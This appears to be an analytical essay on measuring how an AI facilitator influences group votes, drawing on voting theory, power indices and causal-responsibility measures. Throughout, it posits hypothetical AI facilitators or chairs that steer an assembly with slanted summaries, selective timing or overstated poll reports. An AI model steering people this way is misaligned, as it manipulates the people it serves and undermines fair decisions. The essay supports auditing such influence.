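Framing is easier to isolate than choice of information. Researchers can test framing by varying the words of a summary while keeping its facts constant. Changing the facts also changes the words, so to test choice of information, the best they can do is write every selection of facts in the same plain style, and people may disagree about which style is plain.

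Changing when an AI gives its summary also changes what the summary can contain, because at 10:00 the AI can't summarise what members will say at 10:30. If researchers delay a finished summary by half an hour, it will be out of date, and if they let the AI rewrite it, the information changes along with the timing. Speaking order can matter even when the summary comes at the end. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that all five models it tested under-represented people who spoke in the middle of a debate. An AI chair that calls on plan B's supporters in the middle of a meeting and then writes the summary could weaken their case even if its instructions aren't slanted.

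The facilitator in the hiring experiment shows how hard it can be to separate these channels in a realistic system. After new messages, one LLM scored three possible responses from 0 to 100: a summary, a prompt to a quiet member, and an argument against the emerging choice. If the best score was above 70, another LLM wrote that response. The state of the conversation therefore determined the timing, type and content of the message together. Córdova and colleagues randomized only the facilitator as a whole and whether delivery was public or private, so we cannot tell from their data how much each channel contributed to the improvement.

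Researchers could further separate the effects of framing, choice of information and timing by intercepting the AI's messages before they reach the group. The AI would write each message as usual, and software would, at random, pass it on unchanged, rewrite it in plain words, add the missing arguments or hold it until a scheduled time. The rewriting software would add its own style, so readers would have to check its output as well.

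Where even that fails, it is safest to treat framing and information as one channel, the summary. In the example, the summary alone gains 4 votes, timing alone gains 0, and together they gain 5. The Shapley values are therefore 4.5 for the summary and 0.5 for timing. These match the earlier split (1.5 + 3.0 = 4.5) only because no extra votes depend on all three channels at once. An assembly that plans to replace all of the AI's summaries doesn't need the finer split.

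## When does a small shift in opinion change the result of a vote?

In the assembly example, the AI's five votes change the winner because they take plan A past 50, but they would not have done so if plan A had stood at 40 or 60 without the AI. Whether a shift in opinion changes a decision depends on how close the vote is, how many people vote, whether the changes all go the same way, and which rule turns votes into a result. Mathematicians have studied this most closely in a simpler case, where vote counters make random mistakes.

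### Random mistakes

Suppose that each voter chooses A or B by tossing a fair coin, and that a faulty machine then records each vote wrongly with a small probability δ. The *noise stability* of a voting rule is the chance that the result survives these mistakes. O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, uses a rescaled version of it. Let x be the list of votes cast, with +1 for A and −1 for B. Let y be the list that the machine records, and let f be the rule that turns a list into a winner. Then

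Stab(f) = E[f(x) · f(y)] = 2 × (chance that the result survives) − 1

where E is the average over all the coin tosses and mistakes. For majority rule in a large electorate,

Chance that the result changes = arccos(1 − 2δ) / π

where arccos gives the angle, in radians, that has a given cosine. If the machine gets 1% of votes wrong, this is arccos(0.98) / π = 0.064, so about 6% of results change.

The number of voters does not appear in the formula. If 10,000 people vote by coin toss, one side typically leads by about 100 votes. The machine gets about 100 votes wrong, but the mistakes go both ways and mostly cancel, so they typically change the lead by only about 20. With a million voters, the lead and the change in it are both ten times larger, so the odds of changing the result stay the same. The formula is slightly off for small groups, and in an assembly of 99 the same error rate would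 change the result about 5% of the time.

In 2005, Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved that no fair rule can do noticeably better than this, a result known as *majority is stablest*. A fair rule has to meet two conditions. Each option must have an equal chance of winning when everyone tosses a coin, and no voter may have more than a tiny chance, ε, of being *pivotal*, meaning that a change in that one vote would change the result. For any such rule,

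Stab(f) ≤ 1 − (2/π) arccos(1 − 2δ) + a term that shrinks to zero as ε does

Majority rule reaches this limit as the electorate grows. It meets the second condition because each of n voters has about a √(2/(πn)) chance of casting the deciding vote. That is 8% in an assembly of 99 and around 1 in 10,000 with a hundred million voters (Heilman 2021, *Designing Stable Elections*).

Without the condition on pivotal voters, the most stable rule that gives both options an equal chance is dictatorship. If one person's vote decides everything, a 1% error rate changes the result only 1% of the time, because only a mistake in the dictator's vote matters. A rule under which plan A always wins is even more stable. Both rules are stable because they ignore votes, so their stability isn't a reason to use them. A dictatorship is also the easiest rule to exploit deliberately, since someone only has to win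 over one person. Suppose someone can see all the votes and change a fixed number of them. Heilman shows that, among rules that give both options an equal chance, majority rule has the fewest combinations of votes in which that person could reverse the result.

### A push in one direction

In an evenly split electorate, random mistakes change some results, but plan A still wins half of the time. An AI that gives everyone the same slanted summary pushes votes toward one plan, which makes that plan more likely to win.

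Suppose the AI raises every voter's chance of choosing A from 50% to 51%. This is a modest assumption, since models instructed to persuade have moved opinions by around ten points in experiments. On average, 1% of voters switch, as in the faulty machine example, but here they all switch from B to A. With 10,001 voters, about 100 switches add about 200 votes to A's lead, twice the typical lead if everyone voted by coin toss. A's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 98%. With 101 voters, it rises to only about 58%, because one extra vote for A is small compared with the random variation in the vote.

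For a small push, the gain is roughly

Gain in A's chance of winning ≈ push × (sum of all voters' chances of being pivotal)

With 101 voters under majority rule, each has about an 8% chance of being pivotal. These chances sum to about 8, so making every voter one point more likely to support an option raises its chance of winning by about eight points. Under a dictatorship the sum is 1, and the same push raises the option's chance by one point. Kalai (2018) notes in *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games* that the sum is largest under majority rule, and that dictatorship gives the smallest sum of any rule that treats the options alike. Majority rule withstands random mistakes better than any other fair rule and also responds most to a uniform push. Both properties arise because majority rule adds up everyone's votes, so small changes cancel if they point in different directions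 and accumulate if they point the same way.

*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) recounts a result that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If each voter independently has a better than even chance of recognising the better option, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the electorate grows. This is usually a point in favour of majority rule, but the same arithmetic applies if a slanted summary raises each voter's chance of choosing one option above even. A large electorate then becomes almost certain to choose that option.

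### When nobody knows the level of support

The 98% figure is based on the assumptions that people vote independently and that support without the AI is exactly 50%. Kalai calls the assumption that voters choose at random with equal probability "far from realistic". Voters follow the same news and listen to the same speakers, so their opinions shift together and the overall level of support is uncertain.

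Suppose that without the AI, support for A is expected to be 50%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, so 46% or 54% would be unsurprising. The AI raises expected support to 51% and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. In a huge electorate, A wins if support is above 50%, so the AI raises A's chance of winning from 50% to about 60%.

| Voters | A's chance of winning if support is exactly 51% | A's chance if support is 51%, give or take 4 points |
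|---|---|---|
| 101 | 58% | 56% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 59% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 60% |
| 1,000,001 | almost 100% | 60% |

Adding voters averages out individual quirks, but not a swing that all voters share. Mossel gives a more extreme example, in which support for A is equally likely to be anything from just above zero to 100%. If the average is 51%, A's chance of winning is never more than about 51%, however many people vote.

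Even so, a one-point push that raises A's chance of winning by ten points is a lot of influence. The gain depends on how close the vote is likely to be. With the same 4-point uncertainty, a one-point push raises A's chance from 84% to 89% if expected support is 54%, but only from 99.4% to 99.7% if expected support is 60%. Anyone deciding how carefully to check an AI should therefore consider both how close the vote is likely to be and how persuasive the AI is.

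The assembly's vote counts can also be treated as averages over many assemblies, where plan A gets 47 votes without the AI and 52 with it. If members vote independently, the AI raises plan A's chance of winning from 31% to 69%. If members at the same table tend to vote alike (an ICC of 0.2, as in the earlier calculation), the totals vary more, and the chance rises from 38% to 62%. An AI that reliably adds five votes would therefore change the winner in roughly a quarter to two fifths of such assemblies.

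### Changing minds before the discussion

People talk before they vote, so changing one person's first impression can affect other people's votes, while miscounting a vote affects only that vote. In *Thoughts on Noise and Quantum Computation*, Kalai (2018) gives an election example in which this difference is dramatic, as an analogy for errors in quantum computers.

Each voter receives a signal for candidate A or B, decided by a fair coin toss. The signal can stand for a first impression. Voters see the signals of everyone in their community. If one candidate's lead among a community's signals is so large that chance would rarely produce it, everyone there votes for that candidate. Otherwise, each person votes for the candidate their own signal favours.

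Suppose that 100 million voters live in 10,000 communities of 10,000 people, and that a candidate who leads by about 230 people in a community wins over everyone in it. Each candidate gets such a lead by chance in about 1% of communities. About 100 communities vote unanimously for A and about 100 for B, and the candidate with more of these communities almost always wins. The typical winning margin is about 140,000 votes.

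| | 1% of signals change | 1% of votes miscounted | 40% of votes miscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes on their own signal | 6% | 6% | 44% |
| Communities follow large leads | 21% | 0.5% | 11% |

The percentages are the chances that the result changes. Miscounting 1% of the votes typically changes the margin by about 2,000, which is tiny compared with a margin of 140,000. But changing 1% of the signals typically changes the lead in each community by about 20. A lead can fall from 240 to 220, so that the community is no longer unanimous. About a fifth of the unanimous communities stop being unanimous in this way and others become unanimous, which is often enough to change the winner.

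Kalai describes what happens as the communities grow larger and more numerous and the leads that sway them become rarer. Miscounting even 40% of the votes almost never reverses the result, but the result becomes *noise sensitive* to the signals. This means that in a large enough electorate, randomly changing even a tiny fraction of the signals reverses the result about half the time, as if the vote had been held again. He also points out that these random changes leave the overall distribution of votes exactly as it was, so the final tally would not look unusual.

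An AI that writes the briefing influences members' first impressions, before they discuss the plans. Suppose that six of the nine members at an assembly table lean toward plan A, and that the whole table would join any majority of seven or more. If the briefing wins over one more member, plan A gets nine votes from the table instead of six. If that member had changed sides after the discussion, plan A would have gained only one vote. An AI can also trigger this effect by reporting how the table is leaning, because Kalai's example still works if voters see only the results of a poll. A summary that overstates the support for plan A could therefore lead the whole table to vote for it.

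Real tables probably don't behave so neatly, since like-minded tables at the AmericaSpeaks event did not seem to drive their members to extremes. Following the majority also doesn't necessarily make a one-directional push more effective. If tables of nine follow any seven-to-two lead, a one-point push on first impressions moves the vote by about 1.4 points, but the votes also vary about 1.4 times as much from one assembly to the next. Plan A's chance of winning therefore rises by about eight points whether or not tables follow the majority. The example is better evidence that a large margin in the final vote does not prove that an AI's early influence was harmless, since a table may be unanimous only because the AI changed one member's mind early on.

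Looking only at votes can miss an AI facilitator's influence, because the facilitator has no vote. Mossel describes a committee observer who cannot vote, and so is never pivotal, but is likely to convince the other members. He measures a person's *effect* as the chance that A wins when that person favours A, minus the chance that A wins when that person favours B. The observer has a large effect, but so does someone who has no influence and always sides with the expected winner. A match between an AI's leaning and the group's decision is therefore not enough to show that the AI caused the decision.

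### How the decision rule changes the odds

The same opinions can produce different decisions under different voting rules. In the table below, members vote independently, and plan A gets an average of 47 votes without the AI and 52 with it.

| How the assembly decides | A's chance of winning, without AI → with AI | Chance that 1% miscounts change the result, if members are evenly split | Fewest votes with which A can win |
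|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 99 members | 31% → 69% | 5% | 50 |
| Majority of the 11 tables, each with one vote | 34% → 66% | 6% | 30 |
| Two-thirds majority needed for A | almost 0% → less than 1% | almost 0% | 66 |
| One member, chosen by lot, decides | 47% → 53% | 1% | 1 |

Giving each table one vote makes little difference if an AI shifts opinion equally at every table. It matters more if the shift is uneven, because plan A can win with 30 votes by winning six tables five to four. An AI that adds one vote at each of three closely divided tables could decide the result, while five extra votes at tables that already support plan A would not change it. The American electoral college has the same weakness. According to Heilman, the winner of the 2004 presidential election led by about 3 million votes nationwide, but changing 59,301 votes in Ohio would have reversed the result.

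Two-tier voting is also less stable against random mistakes when the groups are large. Heilman estimates that mistakes are about 5.7 times as likely to change the result with 51 states of equal size as under a simple majority, and more than four times as likely with the states' real sizes. The 5.7 figure holds only when mistakes are so rare that they are unlikely to change any state's result. With a 1% error rate, mistakes would typically change the results of about three states, and the multiple falls to about 2.5. More layers make the final result even less stable. Mossel shows that when committees feed larger committees, which feed larger ones again, the final result can become unrelated to the original votes even if the error rate shrinks toward zero as the electorate grows.

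A supermajority requirement changes the vote count at which a small shift matters. The AI's five votes are almost irrelevant when plan A has 47 and needs 66, but they would be decisive if it had 63. The rule also favours whichever plan wins by default. If plan B is the status quo, its supporters need only 34 votes to block plan A, so an AI that leans toward the status quo can decide the vote by swaying far fewer people. The choice of which plan counts as the proposal can matter more than any summary. Heilman describes how the results on majority rule extend to such thresholds. Among rules that give A the same overall chance of winning, a vote threshold is the hardest to overturn by tampering with votes. It is also the least likely to have its result changed by random mistakes, provided no single voter is likely to decide the outcome.

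An assembly that can divide its money between the plans can avoid a tipping point by averaging its members' budgets. Suppose each member gives the whole budget to one plan. Five extra supporters then raise plan A's share of the money from 47% to 53%. Under majority rule, the winner gets all the money, and the same five supporters raise plan A's expected share from about 31% to 69%. Averaging always passes on an AI's influence in full but does not magnify it. It also makes the influence easier to measure, because each group's result is an amount of money and not just a winner. But members can exaggerate. Someone who wants a 60/40 split can ask for 100/0 to pull the average closer to 60/40.

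### More than two options

Small changes in votes are more likely to change the result when there are more than two options. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, simulated elections in which voters rank the candidates, then replaced a random fraction of the ballots with new random ones. With two candidates, replacing 2% of the ballots flips about 1% of them, since half of the new votes match the old ones. This changes the majority result 6.4% of the time. With three or four candidates, the result changes more often.

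| Rule | 3 candidates, 2% redrawn | 3 candidates, 5% redrawn | 4 candidates, 5% redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first choices wins) | 9.5% | 14.9% | 17.7% |
| Borda count (points for each place in the ranking) | 9.6% | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| Instant runoff (eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer the votes) | 10.6% | 16.2% | 22.0% |
| Copeland (most head-to-head wins) | 13.9% | 18.8% | 24.0% |

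Plurality does well partly because it uses only the first choice on each ballot, but it can elect a candidate who would lose to every other candidate one on one. Heilman conjectured that the Borda count is the most stable fair rule that never elects such a candidate. He initially thought instant runoff was the most likely answer, but simulations suggested otherwise. He proved the conjecture only for three candidates, and only when the redrawn ballots have almost no connection to the old ones.

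These simulations measure the effect of random errors, and the voting rules might rank differently if voters were pushed toward one option. For an assembly choosing among three plans, plurality and the Borda count differ too little to matter, but adding a fourth plan raises the chance of a changed result by about three percentage points under either rule when 5% of ballots are redrawn. An AI that suggests an extra option can therefore make the decision less stable even if hardly anyone ranks that option first.

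## How much of the decision can be credited to the AI?

In the assembly example, the AI adds five votes to plan A and changes the winner. But plan A would also have lost if any three of its 52 supporters had voted the other way, so the result did not depend on the AI alone. Measuring the AI's effect shows what it changed, but dividing credit or blame for the result also requires a rule for assigning shares.

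### Power before the vote

Political scientists use *power indices*, which measure how often a voter is pivotal. The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed the *Banzhaf index* in 1965. It is the fraction of the other members' possible vote combinations in which one member's vote decides the result. Each member of the 99-member assembly has a Banzhaf index of 8%, which is the chance, given earlier, of casting the deciding vote.

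Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced the *Shapley–Shubik index* in 1954. Suppose members join a plan's supporters one at a time. The member whose arrival gives the plan enough votes is pivotal, and a member's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal. The index applies the Shapley value, the rule used to divide the AI's five votes among its channels, to winning a vote.

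An AI without a vote scores zero on both indices. Treating the votes it reliably moves as its own bloc fixes this. Suppose a committee of nine needs five votes to pass a plan, and two members always vote as the AI recommends. The AI then counts as one voter with two votes, alongside seven members with one vote each.

The AI is pivotal when three or four of the other seven support the plan, because the plan then passes with the AI's two votes and fails without them. The seven can vote in 2⁷ = 128 ways, and 35 + 35 = 70 of these have three or four supporters. Any other member is pivotal only when the rest cast exactly four votes for the plan. That happens in 30 of 128 combinations, 15 with the AI in favour and 15 with it against.

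For the Shapley–Shubik index, the AI is equally likely to arrive in any of eight places. It is pivotal if it arrives after three or four of the others, so its index is 2/8 = 0.25. The other seven members share the remaining 0.75.

| | Share of the votes | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine members, no AI | 0.111 | 0.27 | 0.111 |
| AI that carries two members | 0.222 | 0.55 | 0.250 |
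| Each of the other seven members | 0.111 | 0.23 | 0.107 |

The Shapley–Shubik indices add up to 1, so each is a share of the total power, and the AI has a quarter of it with two ninths of the votes. Each Banzhaf index is a separate chance of being decisive, so these indices need not add up to 1. The AI's Banzhaf index of 0.55 is the sum of the indices its two followers would have had if they had decided for themselves. The other seven voters lose some power even though each still has one vote.

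Both indices assume a fixed bloc, but people rarely follow an AI every time. If each of the two members follows it half the time and otherwise votes by coin toss, the AI's Banzhaf index falls to 0.27, the same as that of a voting member in a committee without an AI.

The Banzhaf index also assumes that all combinations of votes are equally likely, and the Shapley–Shubik index assumes that all orders are equally likely. If each of the other seven members has an 80% chance of supporting the plan, the AI is pivotal only 14% of the time, not 55%. The Shapley–Shubik index suits a committee whose leanings nobody knows. It equals the AI's chance of being pivotal when the others all have the same chance of supporting the plan and that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

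The five votes in the assembly example are a net gain for plan A, so they do not show that the AI has a bloc of five votes it could deliver to either plan. The experiment on the order of presentation comes closer to showing a bloc, because putting plan A first instead of plan B moved eight votes. But that power lies with whoever sets the order, and the software's designer or a coin toss may set it instead of the AI.

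### Causes of a single result

Power indices describe a committee before anybody has voted. To explain a particular result, lawyers usually start with the *but-for test*, under which an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in civil claims for injury. By this test, the AI caused plan A's victory in the assembly, because plan A would have had only 47 votes without it. None of plan A's 52 supporters caused the victory, because the plan would still have won with 51 votes. It seems odd that a plan could win when none of the votes for it counts as a cause.

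The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a broader definition in 2001. Roughly, an event is an *actual cause* of an outcome if changing some other facts would make the outcome depend on it. If two of plan A's supporters had voted for plan B, plan A would have led 50 to 49, and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. Every supporter's vote is therefore an actual cause of plan A's win.

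It is hard to decide which changes to allow. Under the early versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition, if 17 people vote for one candidate and 2 for another, adding a third candidate who gets no votes makes the two losing voters causes of the winner's victory. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) fixes this by letting the analyst hold other facts at their actual values but not change them. Under that version, any three of plan A's supporters are jointly a cause of its victory, and each is only part of a cause. All the versions agree that anything that passes the but-for test is a cause.

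In 2004, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the early definition into a number:

Degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the voter decisive. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

| Result | Other votes that must change first (k) | Degree of responsibility of each winning voter |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
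| 52–47 (the assembly) | 2 | 1/3 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |

The AI's degree of responsibility for the assembly's decision is 1, because removing it is enough to change the winner. Each of the 52 supporters has a degree of 1/3. These degrees measure how close the result came to depending on each person or thing. They aren't shares of a whole, and here they add up to far more than 1.

A power index and a degree of responsibility can therefore differ widely for the same AI. Suppose the committee of nine passes a plan with the AI's two followers in favour. The AI's degree of responsibility is 1 if the vote is 5–4 or 6–3, 1/2 if it is 7–2, and 1/4 if it is unanimous. If the two followers vote against the plan and it passes anyway, the degree is 0. The AI's Banzhaf index is 0.55 however the committee votes.

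Halpern admits that the formula is naive, and suggests that responsibility might instead halve with each change needed. He also shows that it handles blocs awkwardly. Suppose one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both back the winner. If voters can't split their blocs, the smaller one has no responsibility. If they can, its degree of responsibility is 1/2, and would be the same if it controlled one vote and the other controlled a thousand. The result for an AI likewise depends on whether the analyst assumes its followers can change their votes one at a time.

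### Blame and what people knew

Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the agent's average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one rifle holds live bullets, and no marksman knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

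An AI's beliefs are hard to specify, so the measure is easier to apply to the people who deploy the AI. Suppose the assembly's organisers expected the AI to add five votes to plan A but were unsure how much support the plan would have without it.

| Votes for A without AI | Votes for A with AI | Probability | AI's degree of responsibility for A's victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | 1/4 | 0 (A loses) |
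| 47 | 52 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 55 | 60 | 1/4 | 1/7 |

In the last row, six other supporters would have to switch before the AI's five votes decided the result. The organisers' degree of blame for plan A's victory is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 1/7, or about 0.54.

Organisers who were certain that the AI was neutral would have a degree of blame of 0, however much it steered the vote, which rewards people for not checking. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem with a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 given what the doctor believed, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known, and the blame is then high. Legal theories differ over whether to use what the person knew, should have known, or knows afterwards. Published experiments on AI facilitators add to what organisers should have known, including organisers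 who haven't read them.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame leaves out the agent's intentions and the other options the agent had, so it is not a moral judgment.

### When a human would have moved the same votes

Suppose the organisers had human facilitators standing by who would have moved the same five votes if the AI hadn't been there. Plan A would have won 52 to 47 either way, so the AI gets no credit under the but-for test. The human facilitators did nothing, so they get none either. The test therefore credits nobody for the five members who changed sides.

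This is a case of *overdetermination*, in which more than one thing would have been enough to produce the outcome. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Most people say Suzy broke the bottle, although it would have broken without her.

Giving the AI no credit is correct for some purposes. An organisation that wants to know whether replacing its human facilitators changed the decision should conclude that it did not. In a similar example from Halpern's 2015 paper, a railway engineer sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the two tracks rejoin further on. In a simple model, the engineer did not cause the train to arrive. But giving the AI no credit doesn't explain what changed the minds of the assembly's members.

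In Suzy's case, Halpern holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. For the assembly, the analyst would hold fixed that the human facilitators never spoke. Without the AI, plan A would then have had 47 votes, so the AI is a cause of its victory. The AI's degree of responsibility is 1 if a meeting with no facilitator is a reasonable case to consider. If the organisers would never have allowed such a meeting, the analyst must first suppose that the human facilitators were unavailable, and that extra change lowers the degree to 1/2.

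Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, keep the comparison with a human but use probabilities. The blameworthiness of an action a, relative to a reference action a′, is

δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(bad outcome with a) − P(bad outcome with a′)}

Suppose plan A is the worse plan and members vote independently, so plan A's chance of winning with the AI is 69%.

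| Reference action | Plan A's average votes | Plan A's chance of winning | AI's blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 47 | 31% | 0.38 |
| Trained human facilitators | 50 | 54% | 0.15 |
| Human facilitators who favour plan A | 54 | 82% | 0 |

The AI in the last row is not blamed because the people it replaced were worse. Qi and colleagues partly address this for individual bad outcomes. They call a bad outcome *inevitable* if humans working alone would have produced it too. They consider systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. If the AI decides a case itself and gets it wrong, they hold the AI and the designer of the referral system responsible even when the person would have made the same mistake. They argue that an AI should meet a standard of care whether or not doing so would have changed the result.

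They also reduce blameworthiness when the AI makes decisions cheaper. By that rule, a cheap facilitator that steers an assembly toward a bad plan is less blameworthy than an expensive one that steers it equally far. The plan's opponents seem to have little reason to accept that.

An outcome can also be overdetermined by two influences acting at once. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the Shapley value to divide responsibility in such cases. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Had they braked, the first car would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second a 0.6 chance. To value one car's action, Mu and Najib suppose that the other car did its best to prevent the crash.

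| Cars that don't brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| First car only | 0.6 |
| Second car only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first car's share is 0.64, the average of what its failure to brake adds to the probability of a crash when it is counted first (0.6 − 0.12) and when it is counted second (1 − 0.2). The second car's share is 0.24. The first car's share is larger because it would have been more likely to stop if it had braked. The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car because it is the probability of a crash even if both had braked.

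Now suppose that an AI and a human co-facilitator give the assembly the same slanted account, and that either account alone would raise plan A's chance of winning from 31% to 69%. Removing either one leaves the chance at 69%, so the but-for test gives both zero credit. Mu and Najib's method gives each half of the 38-point increase, or 19 points. Qi and colleagues object that Shapley-based methods tend to blame whoever contributes most to a task, so a facilitator that does most of the work could get most of the blame.

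### Decisions for which nobody is responsible

A *responsibility gap* is an outcome for which no one is responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025) distinguish two meanings of the term in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. A gap can arise because the agent that acted is not a moral agent, which many people think is true of AI systems. It can also arise from the way a group makes decisions, even if all its members are human.

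Naumov and Tao study the second kind. They count a person as responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, that person could have guaranteed a different one whatever anyone else did. In a secret ballot decided by majority, no member can guarantee the outcome, so no member is responsible. Their test is much stricter than Chockler and Halpern's measure, which gives every winning voter in a 6–5 vote a degree of 1.

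In their example, a university dean can make an unpopular decision alone or pass it to a committee of three. The committee members are never individually responsible for the result, but the dean always is, because the dean could have decided the other way before handing the matter over.

They then prove that, when everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an *elected dictatorship*. In such a procedure, however events unfold, at some point one person can secure either outcome alone. That person may differ from case to case. For example, a chair might break a tie one day and a dean might decide alone the next.

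The opposite fault is diffusion, in which several people share responsibility and nobody stands out as the one responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025) show in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that avoiding it also requires a dictator when two people decide, and an elected dictatorship when more than two do. Both results suggest that some uncertainty about who is responsible comes with deciding together, and that the assembly had a responsibility gap before anyone gave it an AI.

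The AI does not fill that gap, because the five votes it adds on average don't guarantee either plan. If it lacks moral agency, it also creates a gap of the other kind, which *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes as a common result of AI decisions. But if a city council convened the assembly and could have chosen either plan itself, the council, like the dean, remains responsible whatever the facilitator did.

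### Matching the measure to the question

A *forecast of power* requires a power index, because nobody has voted yet. An organiser choosing an AI facilitator should estimate how many votes it can move in either direction, then replace the assumption that all combinations of votes are equally likely with survey results on members' leanings.

For an audit of a past decision, the degree of responsibility is a better measure than a yes-or-no test. If the estimate is that plan A would have had 47 votes without the AI, but the true number is 50, correcting the error reverses the verdict of the but-for test. The degree of responsibility falls only from 1 to 1/2, because one more vote against plan A would still have made the AI's contribution decisive. The auditor should also publish the baseline and the estimated change in votes. For an AI that has chaired hundreds of meetings, the change in each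 option's chance of winning is more useful than a verdict on any one meeting.

A *liability question* usually starts with the but-for test and then turns to what the provider or organiser knew or should have known, which the degree of blame represents. The members' own votes also make liability harder to establish. Halpern illustrates the legal doctrine of *intervening causes* with an example in which Anne negligently spills petrol. If Bob then carelessly drops a cigarette in it, Anne is a cause of the fire, but if he does it maliciously, she is not. A company whose AI steered an assembly could argue that the AI was not a cause of the decision because 99 people deliberately cast their own votes afterwards. One could reply that people who vote on a misleading summary are more like the careless Bob, because they do not know it is misleading.

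Courts also rely on common sense about causes, and people's intuitions don't follow the but-for test closely. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to read about an AI that made money by hacking bank accounts. In one experiment, about 160 people read one of three versions of the story and rated, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses.

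| Who chose what | User's causal rating | AI's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| The AI chose both | 48.0 | 78.1 |

In the first version, participants thought that removing either the AI or the user would have reduced the chance of the losses about equally, yet they rated the user as more of a cause. Who chose the harmful method seems to matter most. Participants consistently rated the human as more causal even when the human and the AI did the same thing, so swapping the roles did not simply reverse the ratings. Adding the AI's developer to the story lowered the user's rating but not the AI's.

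By that logic, people would blame the organisers if the organisers had told an AI facilitator to favour plan A, and would blame the AI if the organisers had told it only to run a good meeting. This is a guess, because the AI in Carro and Lagnado's stories carries out the harmful act itself, whereas a facilitator can act only through the people who vote.

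## Can influence be measured on real decisions that happen only once?

The invented assembly comes with a figure for what would have happened without the AI, but a real referendum or council vote happens once and can't be rerun without the AI. Researchers can still randomize voters or polling districts within a referendum, or run a randomized experiment that asks other groups the same question, though each design estimates something different.

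| Design | What it estimates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout: a random few never get the AI | What the AI adds for one voter when nearly everyone else has it | For the AI's whole effect: AI users don't influence the people without it |
| Staggered introduction: places get the AI in random order | The effect on places that have it, compared with places still waiting | Waiting places neither hear from the others nor act in anticipation |
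| Encouragement: a random half receive an invitation to use the AI | The effect on people who use it only because of the invitation | The invitation affects votes only by getting people to use the AI |
| Parallel assemblies: several groups decide the same question | The effect on a whole group's decision | The group whose decision counts resembles the others |
| Replay: another AI receives the recorded discussion | How that AI would have responded | For the effect on votes: simulated members react as real ones would |

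### Keeping the AI from a few people

Suppose a city holds a referendum on plan A and puts an AI assistant on its website to answer questions. The city blocks the assistant for a random 5% of voters, called a *holdout*. Support for plan A is 52% among voters with the assistant and 50% in the holdout, but it would have been 47% if the city had never launched the assistant. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of two points, although the true effect is five, because the assistant also raised support in the holdout by three points through friends and neighbours who had used it. A two-stage design could detect that spillover, but only if some districts had no assistant at all.

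Because the ballot is secret, researchers would have to ask people how they voted. Detecting a two-point difference would take answers from about 5,000 voters without the assistant and many more with it. Researchers could instead withhold the assistant from whole polling districts and use each district's published count, but each district would then provide only one data point.

When Twitter began ranking users' home timelines with machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users as a holdout on a *reverse-chronological feed*, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this group of nearly two million daily active accounts with a sample of users on the personalised feed. In Canada, users with the personalised feed were 43% more likely to see tweets from Liberal legislators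 and 167% more likely to see tweets from Conservative ones. In six of seven countries, the main right-wing party had a significantly larger gain than the main left-wing party. Party made no detectable difference to the gains of individual politicians. The party and individual results can differ because politicians' audiences overlap, and a party's combined reach is not the average of its members' reach.

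Held-out users still saw what users with personalised feeds shared. Huszár and colleagues expected this to narrow the gap between the two groups, so they think their figures probably understate the effect. Twitter had also used earlier comparisons of the groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment changed over time, partly because of the experiment. The same would happen if a company tuned its AI facilitator on the results of its own holdout.

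### What the chronological feed did to the answer

The reverse-chronological feed became the usual comparison because Twitter had used it before, it needs no model of the user, and critics of ranking had proposed going back to it. It also has effects of its own, since accounts that post often take up more of the feed. This may partly explain why posts from news organisations are so much more common there than in X's ranked feed.

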